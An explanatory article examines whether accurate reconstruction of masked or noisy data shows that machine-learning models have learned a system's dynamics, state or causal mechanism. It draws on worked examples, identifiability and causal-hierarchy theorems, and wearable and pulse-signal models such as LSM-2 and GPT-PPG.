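# Does good reconstruction from corrupted inputs show that a model has learned a system's dynamics?

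## What is being inferred, and from what evidence

Many machine-learning models learn by repairing damaged data. Researchers delete part of a recording, an image or a table of measurements, or add noise to it, and train a model to estimate the original from this *corrupted input*. The model's estimate is called a *reconstruction*. Engineers use such models to clean sensor signals and fill gaps in satellite records. Some scientists also treat a good reconstruction as a sign that the model has learned how the underlying system works.

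A pulse sensor shines light into the skin and records the small change in brightness as blood arrives with each heartbeat. Suppose someone deletes half of a thirty-second recording, and a model restores the missing half with the peaks where they should be. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) reported reconstructions much like this in *GPT-PPG* and offered them as a way to denoise signals. An onlooker might draw the stronger conclusion that the model has learned how the circulation works.

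Researchers sometimes treat a model's reconstructions as evidence that it has learned a system's dynamics. In *DARWIN*, van den Elsen and Geffert (2026) noticed that an ocean surface model's nitrate values over land formed a smooth field around isolated known points. They took this as a hint that the model was "capturing underlying processes" as well as filling gaps. This is weak evidence, because training ignored errors over land and an ordinary smoothing filter also spreads values around isolated points. *Learning Interpretable PDE Representations for Generative Reconstructions with Structured Sparsity* (2026) describes a model that rebuilt simulated physical fields from sparse measurements. The paper similarly credits the model with "a strong global prior of the underlying physics", where a prior is the expectation that a model brings to new data.

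### Four claims in one conclusion

The onlooker's conclusion combines four claims. The simplest is that the model reconstructs the data. This claim concerns only the model's output, and anyone can check it by comparing the filled-in values with the originals.

It is a further claim that the model's internal variables contain the system's *state*: the quantities that, with any outside inputs, determine how the system evolves next. For the circulation these would include the pressure in the arteries and the point the heart has reached in its beat, neither of which a fingertip sensor measures directly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Dynamical System Representations for Physiological Time-Series*, use the standard description of such systems, which takes two equations once noise is set aside:

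xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ; Θ)  and  yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at time t, Θ stands for fixed properties of the system, and yₜ is what the sensor records. Reconstruction concerns y. *State recovery* means that one can read x from the model's internal variables. Researchers usually check this with a *probe*, a simple model fitted after training to predict a quantity from those variables. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) also require that a probe of the same simple kind fail on the raw data. If it succeeds, the state was already easy to read from the data, so finding it inside the model tells us little about what training achieved.

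The *dynamics* are the function g, which determines how the state changes over time. *Dynamics recovery* requires the model's internal variables to change as the true state does, and state recovery does not guarantee this. For example, a camera pointed at a clock captures the time in every frame but contains no rule for moving the hands. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) modeled a simulated nerve cell, for which the true equations are available for comparison. They read hidden states off their models almost perfectly, but the rates of change expressed through the same readings disagreed with the equations. They call prediction and state decoding on their own "insufficient evidence" of agreement with the true dynamics.

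The strongest claim concerns *interventions*, in which someone sets a quantity from outside instead of just observing it. Predicting the effect of an intervention correctly requires the *mechanism*, which is the dynamics together with what causes what, including how the system behaves when someone changes part of it. Suppose that pulse rate and blood pressure rise together in everyday recordings because exertion raises both. A drug that slows the pulse may not lower blood pressure by the amount the recordings suggest.

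An *intervention-conditioned prediction* is a forecast made after telling the model that an action was taken. It may reflect only correlation, since people who start a drug, for example, may also change their diet. It is easy to confuse with a *counterfactual prediction*, which is a claim about what would have happened to the same person or system had the action been different. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*. Their model forecasts how a person's measurements will change once a drug appears in that person's record, and they rank such forecasts above ordinary forecasting and below identifying causes.

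The term *world model* can refer to more than one of these claims. Broadly, it means a learned model meant to represent a system's state and predict how it evolves, often in response to actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) includes the effect of actions in its definition. Li and colleagues leave actions out and require only a representation of the state. A paper that reports a world model may therefore be making a claim about state or about interventions, and readers have to check its tests to see which.

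### How models learn to reconstruct

*Masking* means hiding part of the data and having the model fill it in. The best-known version for images comes from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which cut each picture into patches and hid 75% of them at random. One network, the encoder, turned the visible patches into internal variables. A smaller network, the decoder, estimated the missing pixels from those variables, and training reduced the squared error on the hidden patches only.

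A masked autoencoder is a special case of the denoising autoencoder, an older design that takes a corrupted signal and returns a clean one. Diffusion models extend this idea. They are trained to remove noise at many strengths, from faint to almost total, and can then produce new samples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Those steps are a computational procedure, not the dynamics of whatever the data depict, even when a paper calls both "dynamics".

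Hiding data changes what a model can gain from. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, worked this out for a linear model with a single internal variable, which has to choose one weighted combination r of the measured quantities to keep. Let Σ be the covariance matrix: its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, and its other entries record how pairs vary together. The term in the training loss that favours one combination over another is then

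- rᵀΣr when the model sees and reproduces everything;
- ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r when it must predict a hidden share ρ from the rest.

Masking removes the diagonal of the covariance matrix, leaving only the correlations between different quantities. A noisy sensor no longer enters the model's summary just because it varies a lot, since nothing visible predicts its noise. Medina Moreira and colleagues proved that, where noise levels differ enough between quantities, masked training finds the shared factor behind the data once the number of records is a large enough multiple of the number of quantities. Unmasked linear reconstruction misses the factor at any fixed multiple.

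Next-step predictors, such as GPT language models, receive only the past and estimate what comes next. They can fill a gap from left to right, but they cannot use the measurements after it. To forecast further ahead, they use their own predictions as input instead of new measurements. This is called a *rollout*, and errors can build up during it. Masked models usually receive the measurements on both sides of a gap. Chen, Xu and colleagues object that this lets a model fill in the past from the future, and so rely on relationships that do not reflect any causal process in the body. Next-step training avoids that shortcut, but accurate forecasts do not prove that a model has learned the system's dynamics either. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of Kepler, whose ellipses predicted the positions of planets before Newton explained them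 with a law of force.

### Kinds of corruption

How hard it is to reconstruct data depends on how the data were corrupted. Added noise leaves every measurement present but inexact, and averaging neighbouring values removes much of the noise. Scattered missing points are often no harder to handle, since each usually has an intact value close by. In both cases, much of the original can be recovered by *interpolation*, which estimates values from nearby or similar data without using the rule that generated them.

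Long gaps remove the observed values closest to a missing one. In practice, sensor failures and system downtime cause these gaps, and *Zeus* (2026) imitates them by drawing gap lengths from a distribution with a mean of eight time steps. When a whole channel is missing, the window contains no values of that quantity, so the model has to infer it from other quantities and from what it learned in training.

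A model can also be tested on a kind of corruption absent from its training. *From Reconstruction to Imputation* (2026) does this by removing an entire channel from the input of models trained on scattered points, short runs or blocks of missing data. Such a test is *out of distribution*, meaning that it differs from the training data in a stated way, and that difference determines what the test measures. An unfamiliar gap in a familiar kind of heartbeat tests the model's skill at repair. If the gap is familiar but the patient's heart behaves unlike any in the training data, the test measures whether the regularities the model learned still hold for that heart, which is closer to the question about dynamics.

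The ocean model shows how much the choice of gap can matter. In early experiments, van den Elsen and Geffert found that the reconstructions relied mostly on interpolation from neighbouring locations, so they began to hide large regions and entire months as well as random patches. The model reconstructed the missing months visibly worse than the rest. They suspect this is because the task is harder and because monthly averages are too coarse to carry much information from one time step to the next. The weak result on months is more informative about ocean dynamics than the good result on patches.

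### When a success counts as evidence

A success is evidence for learned dynamics only so far as a model without them would probably have failed. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds after the test = odds before × P(success | dynamics learned) / P(success | dynamics not learned)

Suppose a model with the right dynamics would pass a test 95 times in 100. If a model without them would pass 90 times, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has the right dynamics by only about 1.06. If a model without them would pass only 10 times, a pass multiplies those odds by 9.5, even though the reconstruction could look identical in both cases.

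Researchers can't know exactly how likely a model without the dynamics is to reconstruct well, so they estimate it by running a baseline that plainly lacks them, such as a straight line across the gap or a linear model. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) shows why the baseline is necessary. With half the points missing at random, linear interpolation beat MoTM, a learned model. At 70% missing the two were roughly level, and on gaps of two and four days MoTM was far ahead. A high score on the scattered points would not have been evidence that MoTM had learned anything beyond smoothness. Its lead on the long gaps shows that it captured something linear interpolation misses, but that could be a daily rhythm. A fairer baseline for those gaps would copy the values from the same hours of the previous day.

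Baselines can also show how large an advantage is. Van den Elsen and Geffert pretrained a version of the ocean model without data on water colour or plankton, then adapted it to predict chlorophyll. Its average error was 0.062 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with 0.070 for the best small network that worked directly from the same kinds of measurement and 0.072 for a standard decision-tree method. Better-learned correlations between chlorophyll and the other variables, some of which are very closely related to it, would explain this modest gain just as well as a grasp of ocean processes would.

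The baseline has to be strong. A model trained on millions of heartbeats may be able to fill a gap by blending similar ones, so it could beat a straight line drawn across the gap without having learned the heart's dynamics. In an extreme case described by Li and colleagues, a program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses with perfect accuracy by looking up move sequences in a stored table, without having any real model of the game.

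### Why a hard gap might reveal the system, and why it might not

The best argument for treating good reconstruction as evidence of understanding is that shortcuts fail when most of the input is missing. Kaiming He and colleagues hid most of each image because a model can restore a single missing patch from its neighbours with little understanding of the scene. As they raised the hidden share towards 75%, the accuracy of a linear probe that classified the images rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. Difficulty alone was not enough, however, since hiding the same 75% in large blocks gave only 63.9%.

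Heart signals are an example closer to dynamics. In each heartbeat, the electrical signal comes first and the pulse reaches the skin after a delay. *Physiology-Aware Masked Cross-Modal Reconstruction for Biosignal Representation Learning* (2026) argues that when both signals are partly visible, a model can fill the gaps in each from the surrounding parts of the same signal, without using the delay. Its method instead rebuilds the electrical signal from the pulse and only a little of the electrical signal. A model with the wrong delay then puts the peaks in the wrong places, which increases its error. Within the paper's simplified model of the heart, the best possible reconstruction depends on the true delay. On this view, a model can fill a hard enough gap only by using the system's regularities.

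The main doubt is that many different mechanisms can produce the same regularities. A correlation between two quantities is the same whether the first drives the second, the second drives the first or something else drives both. A model can also use the right delay without containing anything about what would lengthen it. Visible motion can be just as ambiguous. *Watching Physics* (Holthusen, Linka and Kuhl, 2026) compared a generated video of a beating heart with a mechanical simulation. The video reproduced the overall rhythm of contraction and relaxation, but the muscle forces and internal blood flow that drive this motion could not be inferred from the visible surface.

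Mathematicians state the doubt in terms of whether a system is *identifiable*, meaning that no other model fits the available data equally well, up to harmless relabelling. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked prediction tasks*, studied simple systems that jump at random between hidden states. They proved that two different systems can share exactly the same best predictor of one observation from another, so a perfect score on that task could not be used to distinguish them. When the task was to predict two observations jointly from a third, the best predictor did determine the system. The strength of the doubt therefore depends on what is hidden, what stays visible and what the model has to predict.

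## What the best possible reconstruction depends on

The most accurate reconstruction of hidden data possible from a given input depends only on the statistics of the data. If a model achieves this accuracy, what its success reveals about the system depends on how much information about the system those statistics contain, and how much of that information the particular test requires.

### The average of the hidden values

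Many reconstruction models learn by reducing squared error. Let h be a hidden value, v the visible values and c the model's estimate. Over all cases with the same v, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(h − c)² | v] = Var(h | v) + (E[h | v] − c)²

Here E[h | v] and Var(h | v) are the mean and variance of the hidden value across those cases. Only c depends on the model, so the error is smallest when c = E[h | v], which makes the last term zero. The remaining error is Var(h | v), which no model can reduce.

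Both terms depend only on the joint distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of hidden and visible values occurs. If each combination occurs as often under one mechanism as under another, the two mechanisms have the same best reconstruction, whichever part of the data is hidden. This is also true for other measures of error. Under absolute error, for example, the best estimate is the median of the hidden value instead of its average, but the median also depends only on the joint distribution.

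The estimate with the lowest squared error can be a value that never occurs. If a hidden value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, that estimate is 0. A blurred reconstruction may therefore be optimal by this measure. A model that instead produces a realistic reconstruction by sampling perfectly from the possible values has, on average, twice the lowest achievable squared error.

The joint distribution of measurements recorded over time carries information about a system's dynamics. If the measurements include the whole state, the distribution shows how often each state follows another, which describes statistically how the system evolves. An ideal reconstruction reflects this rule of evolution wherever the rule affects the hidden values. But a good score may barely depend on the rule, measurements often leave out part of the state, and different causes can produce the same distribution.

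### Removing Gaussian noise

When the corruption is added Gaussian noise, a short formula gives the average. Let x be the clean data, σ² the variance of the noise and x̃ = x + noise the corrupted input. Write p_σ for the probability density of the noisy data. Then

E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, which points in the direction where the log density rises fastest. The best denoiser therefore moves each input towards more common data, by an amount that grows with the noise. The formula comes from differentiating p_σ, which is the clean density blurred by a Gaussian. Each possible clean value x contributes in proportion to (x − x̃)/σ², so the gradient of log p_σ equals (E[x | x̃] − x̃)/σ².

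Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The noisy data have variance 2, the gradient is −x̃/2, and the best estimate is half the observed value.

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula, after Maurice Tweedie. Hyvärinen (2024), in *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising*, also credits Miyasawa, who published it independently in 1961. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the formula to explain why a diffusion model trained to remove noise also learns this gradient. The gradient describes how the density changes across data values, not how a system changes over time.

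A perfect denoiser determines the whole distribution of the data, even if it works at only one noise level. Its corrections give the slope of log p_σ everywhere, where p_σ is the density of the noisy data. The slope determines p_σ, and mathematically undoing the Gaussian blur then gives the distribution of the clean data. Hyvärinen used this in an algorithm that repeatedly adds noise and then takes half of the denoising step. When the noise is small, the algorithm produces approximate samples of the clean data.

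Real denoisers fall short of the best possible reconstruction, and it is hard to tell where from the average error. If one input in a thousand comes from a rare condition, and the model's squared error there is a hundred times its usual size, the average squared error rises by only about 10%. A denoiser can therefore have a low average error and still have learned almost nothing about how the system behaves in that condition.

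### A short gap and a long forecast

A simple system shows how much a test can depend on the rule of evolution. At each step, a quantity keeps nine tenths of its value and receives a random push:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + ε

The pushes ε are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. Over a long time, x has mean 0 and variance 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. The measurements record x exactly, so the rule is the only thing to learn.

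Delete one point and call it m. Its neighbours are u, just before, and w, just after. The rule makes m likely if it is close to 0.9u and if w is close to 0.9m, so the probability of m given both neighbours is proportional to

exp(−½ [(m − 0.9u)² + (w − 0.9m)²])

This is a bell curve in m, so its average is also its peak, where the bracket is smallest. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives 1.81m = 0.9(u + w). The best estimate is therefore

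m = (0.9/1.81)(u + w) ≈ 0.497(u + w)

with error variance 1/1.81 = 0.5525. Someone who knows nothing about the system might simply average the two neighbours, which puts a weight of 0.5 on each. The error variance of that estimate is 0.5526. To distinguish the two methods at two standard errors, a tester would need about 60,000 independent gaps.

The plain average is the best estimate for a different system, the random walk x(t+1) = x(t) + ε, which has no tendency to return to zero. A model with this wrong rule still fills the gap almost perfectly. Even the exact weight would not identify the right rule. For a coefficient b, the weight is b/(1 + b²), which is the same for 0.9 and 1/0.9 (about 1.11), even though a system with the larger coefficient grows without limit.

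Forecasting ten steps ahead is a much better test. The best forecast multiplies the current value by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Its error variance is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁹ = 4.62. The random-walk rule, which repeats the last value, has an error variance of 6.86, 48% higher. About 40 independent forecasts would be enough to detect the difference.

The table adds three other tasks, and a baseline that always guesses the long-run mean of zero. All the figures are error variances.

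| What the model must estimate | Correct rule | Random-walk rule | Always guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing point, both neighbours visible | 0.5525 | 0.5526 | 5.26 |
| Middle of a nine-point gap, both ends visible | 2.54 | 2.60 | 5.26 |
| Value 6 steps ahead | 3.78 | 4.93 | 5.26 |
| Value 10 steps ahead | 4.62 | 6.86 | 5.26 |
| Value 40 steps ahead | 5.26 | 10.37 | 5.26 |

The nine-point gap is much harder to fill than the single missing point, since its smallest possible error is more than four times as large. Filling it is still a poor test of whether a model has learned the rule, because the random-walk estimate is only 2% worse than the best. The measurements on both sides constrain the estimate so much that knowing the rule improves it little. In a system that oscillated several times within the gap, a straight line between the ends would do far worse.

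Forecasts six or seven steps ahead are the most informative test, because the correct rule has its largest lead there over the better of the two baselines, guessing zero and repeating the last value. At ten steps, guessing zero already beats repeating the last value, and the correct rule improves on that guess by only 12%. At forty steps, the current value carries almost no information, so the best forecast is practically zero and a model gains almost nothing by knowing the rule.

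### The same data from different causes

In that system, the right task can distinguish the correct rule from the wrong one. But there may be no task that can distinguish the correct causes from the wrong ones, even with unlimited recordings.

Let X and Y be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation 0.8. One mechanism that produces them draws X at random and then sets Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.36. Another draws Y first and then sets X = 0.8Y + noise, with the same noise variance. Both mechanisms produce the same joint distribution, because the means, variances and correlation completely determine a joint Gaussian distribution.

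The best reconstruction of Y from X is therefore 0.8X in both cases, with error variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Reconstructing X from Y, or removing noise from both, doesn't distinguish the mechanisms either. Suppose an experimenter sets X to 2. The mean of Y becomes 1.6 if X causes Y, but stays at 0 if Y causes X, because setting X doesn't change its cause. It also stays at 0 if an unmeasured third quantity causes both.

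The reconstruction formula would correctly predict the experiment's result under one mechanism but be badly wrong under the others. If X has no effect on Y, the prediction's expected squared error is 3.56, about ten times the error of the reconstruction.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a drug that is associated with higher survival but lowers survival on average. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. If everyone received the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. A model reconstructs missing survival records best by using the 74% and 32% rates, but anyone who took the difference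 between those rates as the drug's effect would recommend a drug that lowers survival.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The example is an instance of a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system with a *structural causal model*. It consists of background variables with a probability distribution, and one function for each observed variable that computes its value from other variables. They represent an intervention by replacing one variable's function with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged.

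Such a model can be used to answer questions at three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers the distribution of passively collected data, and doing covers the distribution after an intervention. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who died untreated would have survived with the drug.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every model, another has the same observational distribution but responds differently to at least one intervention.

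If the observed variables are related, the proof constructs a rival model in which they all depend only on one hidden variable, so setting one has no effect on the others. If they are unrelated, the rival contains an effect that never appears in passive data. For example, suppose two fair coins decide who receives a treatment and who recovers. A patient receives the treatment when the coins match, and recovers when the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but they never receive it because their coins differ. Treatment and recovery are therefore independent in the passive data, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

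The theorem assumes that there are finitely many observed variables, that each has finitely many values, and that no variable affects itself through a loop. It can still apply to feedback that takes time, because such feedback can be written with a separate variable for each moment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), which also covers infinite models, likewise finds that the observational distribution never determines every interventional distribution.

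The theorem still applies to larger networks. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built causal models out of neural networks and proved that these can represent any structural causal model of this kind exactly, including its interventions and counterfactuals. They also proved that training such a network to match observational data almost never guarantees the right answers about interventions. A network that could represent the true mechanism may learn a different one that fits the data equally well.

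These are limits on what data can establish without further assumptions. With a diagram of which variables may affect which, researchers can calculate the effects of some interventions from passive data. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that decides when this is possible. Experiments, such as stimulating individual neurons, also help by adding interventional data.

For recordings over time, it is natural to assume that causes come before their effects. If the measurements also include the whole state, and no unmeasured influence acts on several quantities at once, then what follows a given state is the same whether the state arose naturally or someone set it. A correct one-step forecast therefore also predicts what happens after someone sets the state, but only for states that the training data cover. If two quantities almost always move together, the data contain few examples of what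 happens when one moves alone. The argument does not apply to interventions that change the rule itself, such as a drug that alters how heart cells conduct electricity.

### Recovering a hidden state from its history

Most measurements include only part of a system's state. The best theoretical support for learning dynamics from them is a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981, which shows that a history of one measured quantity can substitute for all the unmeasured ones.

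The weather scientist Edward Lorenz's model of convection, in which fluid rises and sinks as it is heated from below, is a good illustration. It has three quantities:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

With these numbers the motion is chaotic, and its path loops around two centres. Suppose a sensor records only x. A single reading doesn't determine y and z, but a few successive readings also show how fast x is changing. The first equation then gives y = x + (dx/dt)/10. From the rate of change of y, the second equation gives z = 28 − (y + dy/dt)/x, as long as x is not zero. The whole state can therefore be calculated from a short stretch of x.

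This calculation uses the equations, whereas Takens's theorem requires only that suitable equations exist. If the state has n dimensions, then for almost any smooth rule and almost any smooth measurement, 2n + 1 successive readings determine the state uniquely. The Lorenz system has three dimensions, so seven readings are enough. The mapping between lists of readings and states is smooth in both directions, so the readings can serve as coordinates for the state.

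The theorem also connects prediction to dynamics. Moving a history forward one step means dropping the oldest reading and adding the next one. A perfect next-step predictor supplies that new reading, so updating the history with its predictions reproduces the true dynamics in different coordinates. This is about the closest theory gets to showing that accurate prediction amounts to learning a system's dynamics.

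The assumptions are demanding. The rule must be deterministic, smooth, reversible and constant over time, the state must stay within a bounded region, and the readings must be free of noise. "Almost any" measurement also allows exceptions, such as measuring only z in the Lorenz system. Reversing the signs of both x and y leaves all three equations unchanged, so two states on opposite wings that differ only in those signs produce the same history of z. A model could therefore forecast z as well as possible without containing any information about which wing the system is on, and so fail to recover its state.

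Takens's theorem does not cover interventions. If someone suddenly changes y, the recent readings of x still come from the undisturbed motion, and the history matches no actual state until new readings have replaced the old ones. A predictor trained on histories also has the number 28 built into its behaviour, and the data don't show how to change it. The theorem also does not address what a trained network contains. The information is already in the recording before training, so researchers also need to try their probe on the raw history.

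### When a world model can learn the full state

*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (Ross, Drygala and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea from control theory to models of physical simulations. The models compress each frame by averaging over square patches, predict the next compressed frame from several earlier ones, and reconstruct the full frame. The central condition is *observability*, which means that no two different starting states produce the same sequence of compressed frames.

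Ross and colleagues show that if a system is observable, some exact function predicts the next compressed frame from a long enough history. They also prove that, given enough training runs, one network can learn to make that prediction and another can learn to reconstruct the full state, both to any desired accuracy. Together the two networks advance the full state by one step. The proof assumes a bounded state, a deterministic rule and starting states drawn from every part of the state space. It also requires full states as training targets, which researchers have for simulations but rarely for a living body. Ross and colleagues don't estimate how many runs would be enough.

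Under those conditions, the theory shows that both the state and the dynamics can be recovered, on average over states like those in training. Like Takens's theorem, it does not cover what happens when someone changes the rule.

A linear system has basic patterns that each keep their shape as they grow, shrink or oscillate. The system is observable if and only if every one of these patterns leaves some trace in the compressed frames. Ross and colleagues proved that the ordinary heat and wave equations fail this test under patch averaging when the material is uniform. A ripple that completes a whole cycle within each patch leaves no trace, because its peaks and troughs average to zero.

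The experiments partly matched the theory. For a material whose conductivity varied from place to place, the error fell as the history grew to 16 frames and then levelled off. Each patch covered 16 pixels, so 16 compressed frames held roughly as many numbers as one full frame. For the uniform material, the model performed poorly even at predicting the compressed frames. Lack of observability alone does not explain that failure. A ripple that never shows up in the averages cannot affect their later values, so an exact rule for predicting the averages should still exist, though the model may have had trouble finding it.

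Nobody knows whether a turbulent flow around a cylinder is observable, but in the same study Ross and colleagues take the quality of the model's output as experimental evidence that it is. Correlations over time in the generated videos mostly stayed within the range seen in the real flow, although the model tended to exaggerate the short-term ones. This evidence is limited because, as the Lorenz example shows, a model can predict a measured quantity well even when that quantity's history leaves part of the state undetermined.

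### Which masked predictions determine a hidden system

Takens's theorem and observability concern deterministic systems and forecasts, while the masked-prediction results of Liu and colleagues concern random systems. The proofs of those results show why only some tasks determine the system.

The systems are *hidden Markov models*. At each step, an unseen state takes one of k values and produces one visible symbol. The system's dynamics are given by a matrix T, which contains the probabilities of moving between states. A second matrix, O, contains the probabilities that each state produces each symbol. The question is whether the best predictor for a given task determines both matrices, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the hidden states.

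Consider predicting the next symbol from the current one. When all symbols are equally common, the best predictor is proportional to the matrix product O T Oᵀ, where Oᵀ is O with its rows and columns exchanged. Let R be a rotation, so that R Rᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing O by OR and T by RᵀTR gives

(OR)(RᵀTR)(OR)ᵀ = O T Oᵀ

The rotations cancel, so the predictor stays the same even though the system has changed. With three hidden states, a small enough rotation about a suitable axis keeps every entry a valid probability.

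Adding more tasks that predict one symbol from another does not help identify the hidden dynamics. Liu and colleagues proved that two different systems can share the best predictors for the next symbol, the previous one, and the symbols two steps away in either direction. The same cancellation works at any distance, so even the best possible prediction of any missing symbol from any single visible one would not determine the hidden dynamics.

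A harder task, predicting two of three consecutive symbols jointly from the remaining one, removes the ambiguity. The predictions give a probability for each pair of symbols, for each value of the given symbol, so they form a table with three axes. Under suitable conditions, such a table has only one decomposition into simple parts, whereas a table with two axes usually has many. The best predictor then determines T and O.

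The easier task, predicting one reading from its neighbour, is enough to determine the system if the sensor instead gives continuous readings, with those from each hidden state scattered in a Gaussian cloud around that state's own centre. The predictor then has to match a whole curved function, whose shape reveals the centres, rather than the finite table of values that a finite set of symbols provides.

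All these results assume that every hidden state is equally common over time, that there are no more states than symbols or measured dimensions, and that neither matrix is degenerate. In the discrete case, every symbol must also be possible. The continuous case requires clouds of the same known shape, with centres at the same known distance from the origin. The results cover only perfect predictors and give no estimate of how much a small error matters.

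Where the conditions hold, the predictor's outputs determine the dynamics, and with them the probability of each hidden state given the observations. A neural network with the same outputs need not store T or the hidden state in any readable form. Predicting how the system responds to interventions also requires assuming that the arrows in the hidden Markov model represent causes.

Ordinary masked autoencoders don't quite fit either type of task. Training on squared error gives a separate average for each hidden value, without the joint frequencies that made the discrete system identifiable. But these models usually see many values at once, while the tasks in the theorems show only one. Liu and colleagues leave open how the number of visible and predicted values affects the result. For physiological recordings, Chen, Xu and colleagues proved a related theorem about pairs of series from the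 same system. It shows that the fixed properties the two series share are isolated only when one series is completely hidden.

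## Wearable and heart signals with missing data

Wrist-worn devices lose data every day because the battery needs charging, the strap slips, or the device switches off a sensor to save power. Researchers have built several models to cope with these gaps, and such models are useful whether or not they have learned how the body works. Tests of these models also show what makes a gap hard to fill.

### Training on incomplete records

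In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 40 million hours of data from 60,440 people with smartwatches or fitness trackers. Each record covers one day and has 26 measurements for every minute, such as heart rate, step count and skin temperature, which the devices compute from five sensors. None of the 1.6 million records was complete, and on average 49% of the values were missing.

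LSM-2's predecessor, LSM-1, needed complete records, so gaps in its training data were filled by linear interpolation, and the model learned partly from invented values. LSM-2's encoder skips both natural gaps and those added deliberately for training, and its decoder receives the same learned placeholder for both. Only the deliberate gaps count towards the training error, because only those have recorded true values.

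For each record, training chooses one of three ways to hide data:

- 80% of ten-minute patches, scattered across measurements and times, to imitate noise;
- 50% of ten-minute slots, across all measurements, to imitate a watch that is off the wrist;
- 50% of the measurements, for the whole day, to imitate sensors that are off.

The table lists the mean squared error for several kinds of gap. For comparison, filling scattered patches with each measurement's average gives an error between 0.92 and 0.96.

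| What is hidden | Share of the data | LSM-2 | LSM-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered patches | 30% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Scattered patches | 80% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Everything for 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Everything for 60 minutes | 4% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 6 of the 26 measurements | 23% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 12 of the 26 measurements | 46% | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The share of hidden data is a poor measure of how hard the task is. LSM-2's error is more than twice as large for a single missing hour as for scattered patches that make up 80% of the day's data. With 80% of the patches hidden, about five of the 26 measurements are still visible in a typical ten-minute slot, and many of the measurements carry overlapping information. Ten of them come from the pulse sensor, including the heart rate and the median time between beats. Either one nearly determines the other, since a median interval of 1,000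 milliseconds means about 60 beats a minute. A missing hour removes every measurement at once, so the model can't estimate one from another taken at the same time.

The same overlap makes it easier to restore whole measurements. If a tester hides 12 of the 26 at random, all ten pulse measurements are hidden only about once in 80,000 draws. The low error of 0.27 is therefore weak evidence that the model could infer a person's pulse from movement and skin temperature. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the strong correlations between measurements from the same sensor.

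LSM-2 easily beat linear interpolation, which had an error of 0.57 with 30% of patches hidden and 0.74 with 80% hidden. But interpolation fills a gap using only the same measurement at other times, whereas LSM-2 can also use other measurements at the same time. Interpolation cannot fill a measurement that is missing all day, so the only simple baseline in that case was the average, with an error of about 1.3. A regression that predicts each measurement from the others would have been a fairer comparison. Xu and colleagues left out a standard method of this kind because it makes assumptions about missing data that their records violate and had done worse than interpolation in earlier work.

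LSM-2's reconstruction accuracy also depends on the kinds of gaps used in training. A version trained only with scattered patches missing had a slightly lower error than LSM-2 on such patches (0.19 versus 0.20), but a higher error on hour-long gaps (0.58 versus 0.45). If the model had mainly learned how these signals evolve, one might expect the choice of training gaps to matter less.

All these tests hide values that a sensor recorded. Natural gaps occur at particular times, such as when people take their watch off to sleep, and the relationships between measurements may be different then. Nobody can check the model's estimates for those hours without a second device.

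Xu and colleagues also removed entire sensors and measured how well a linear probe could still classify people or activities. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Without the accelerometer, LSM-2's score for recognising 20 activities fell from 0.47 to 0.20, while LSM-1's fell from 0.47 to 0.14. Without the pulse sensor, LSM-2's score for detecting high blood pressure fell only from 0.65 to 0.61. LSM-2 did better than LSM-1 in 11 of 12 such tests.

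### Filling a pulse signal second by second

GPT-PPG works with the raw pulse wave. Chen, Ding and colleagues trained it on more than 200 million thirty-second recordings from intensive care patients. To test reconstruction, they blanked out random one-second stretches and had the model fill them in from left to right. The test recordings came from a different collection, assembled at Stanford.

They varied the share of the signal that was hidden from 10% to 90%. On signals scaled to run from 0 to 1, the average absolute error stayed below 0.1 until about 40% was hidden, then rose sharply. Hiding more of the signal also lengthens the gaps. When each second has the same chance of being hidden, a gap lasts 1.7 seconds on average at 40%, 3.3 seconds at 70% and 10 seconds at 90%. Longer gaps require longer rollouts, in which small errors in beat timing can build up.

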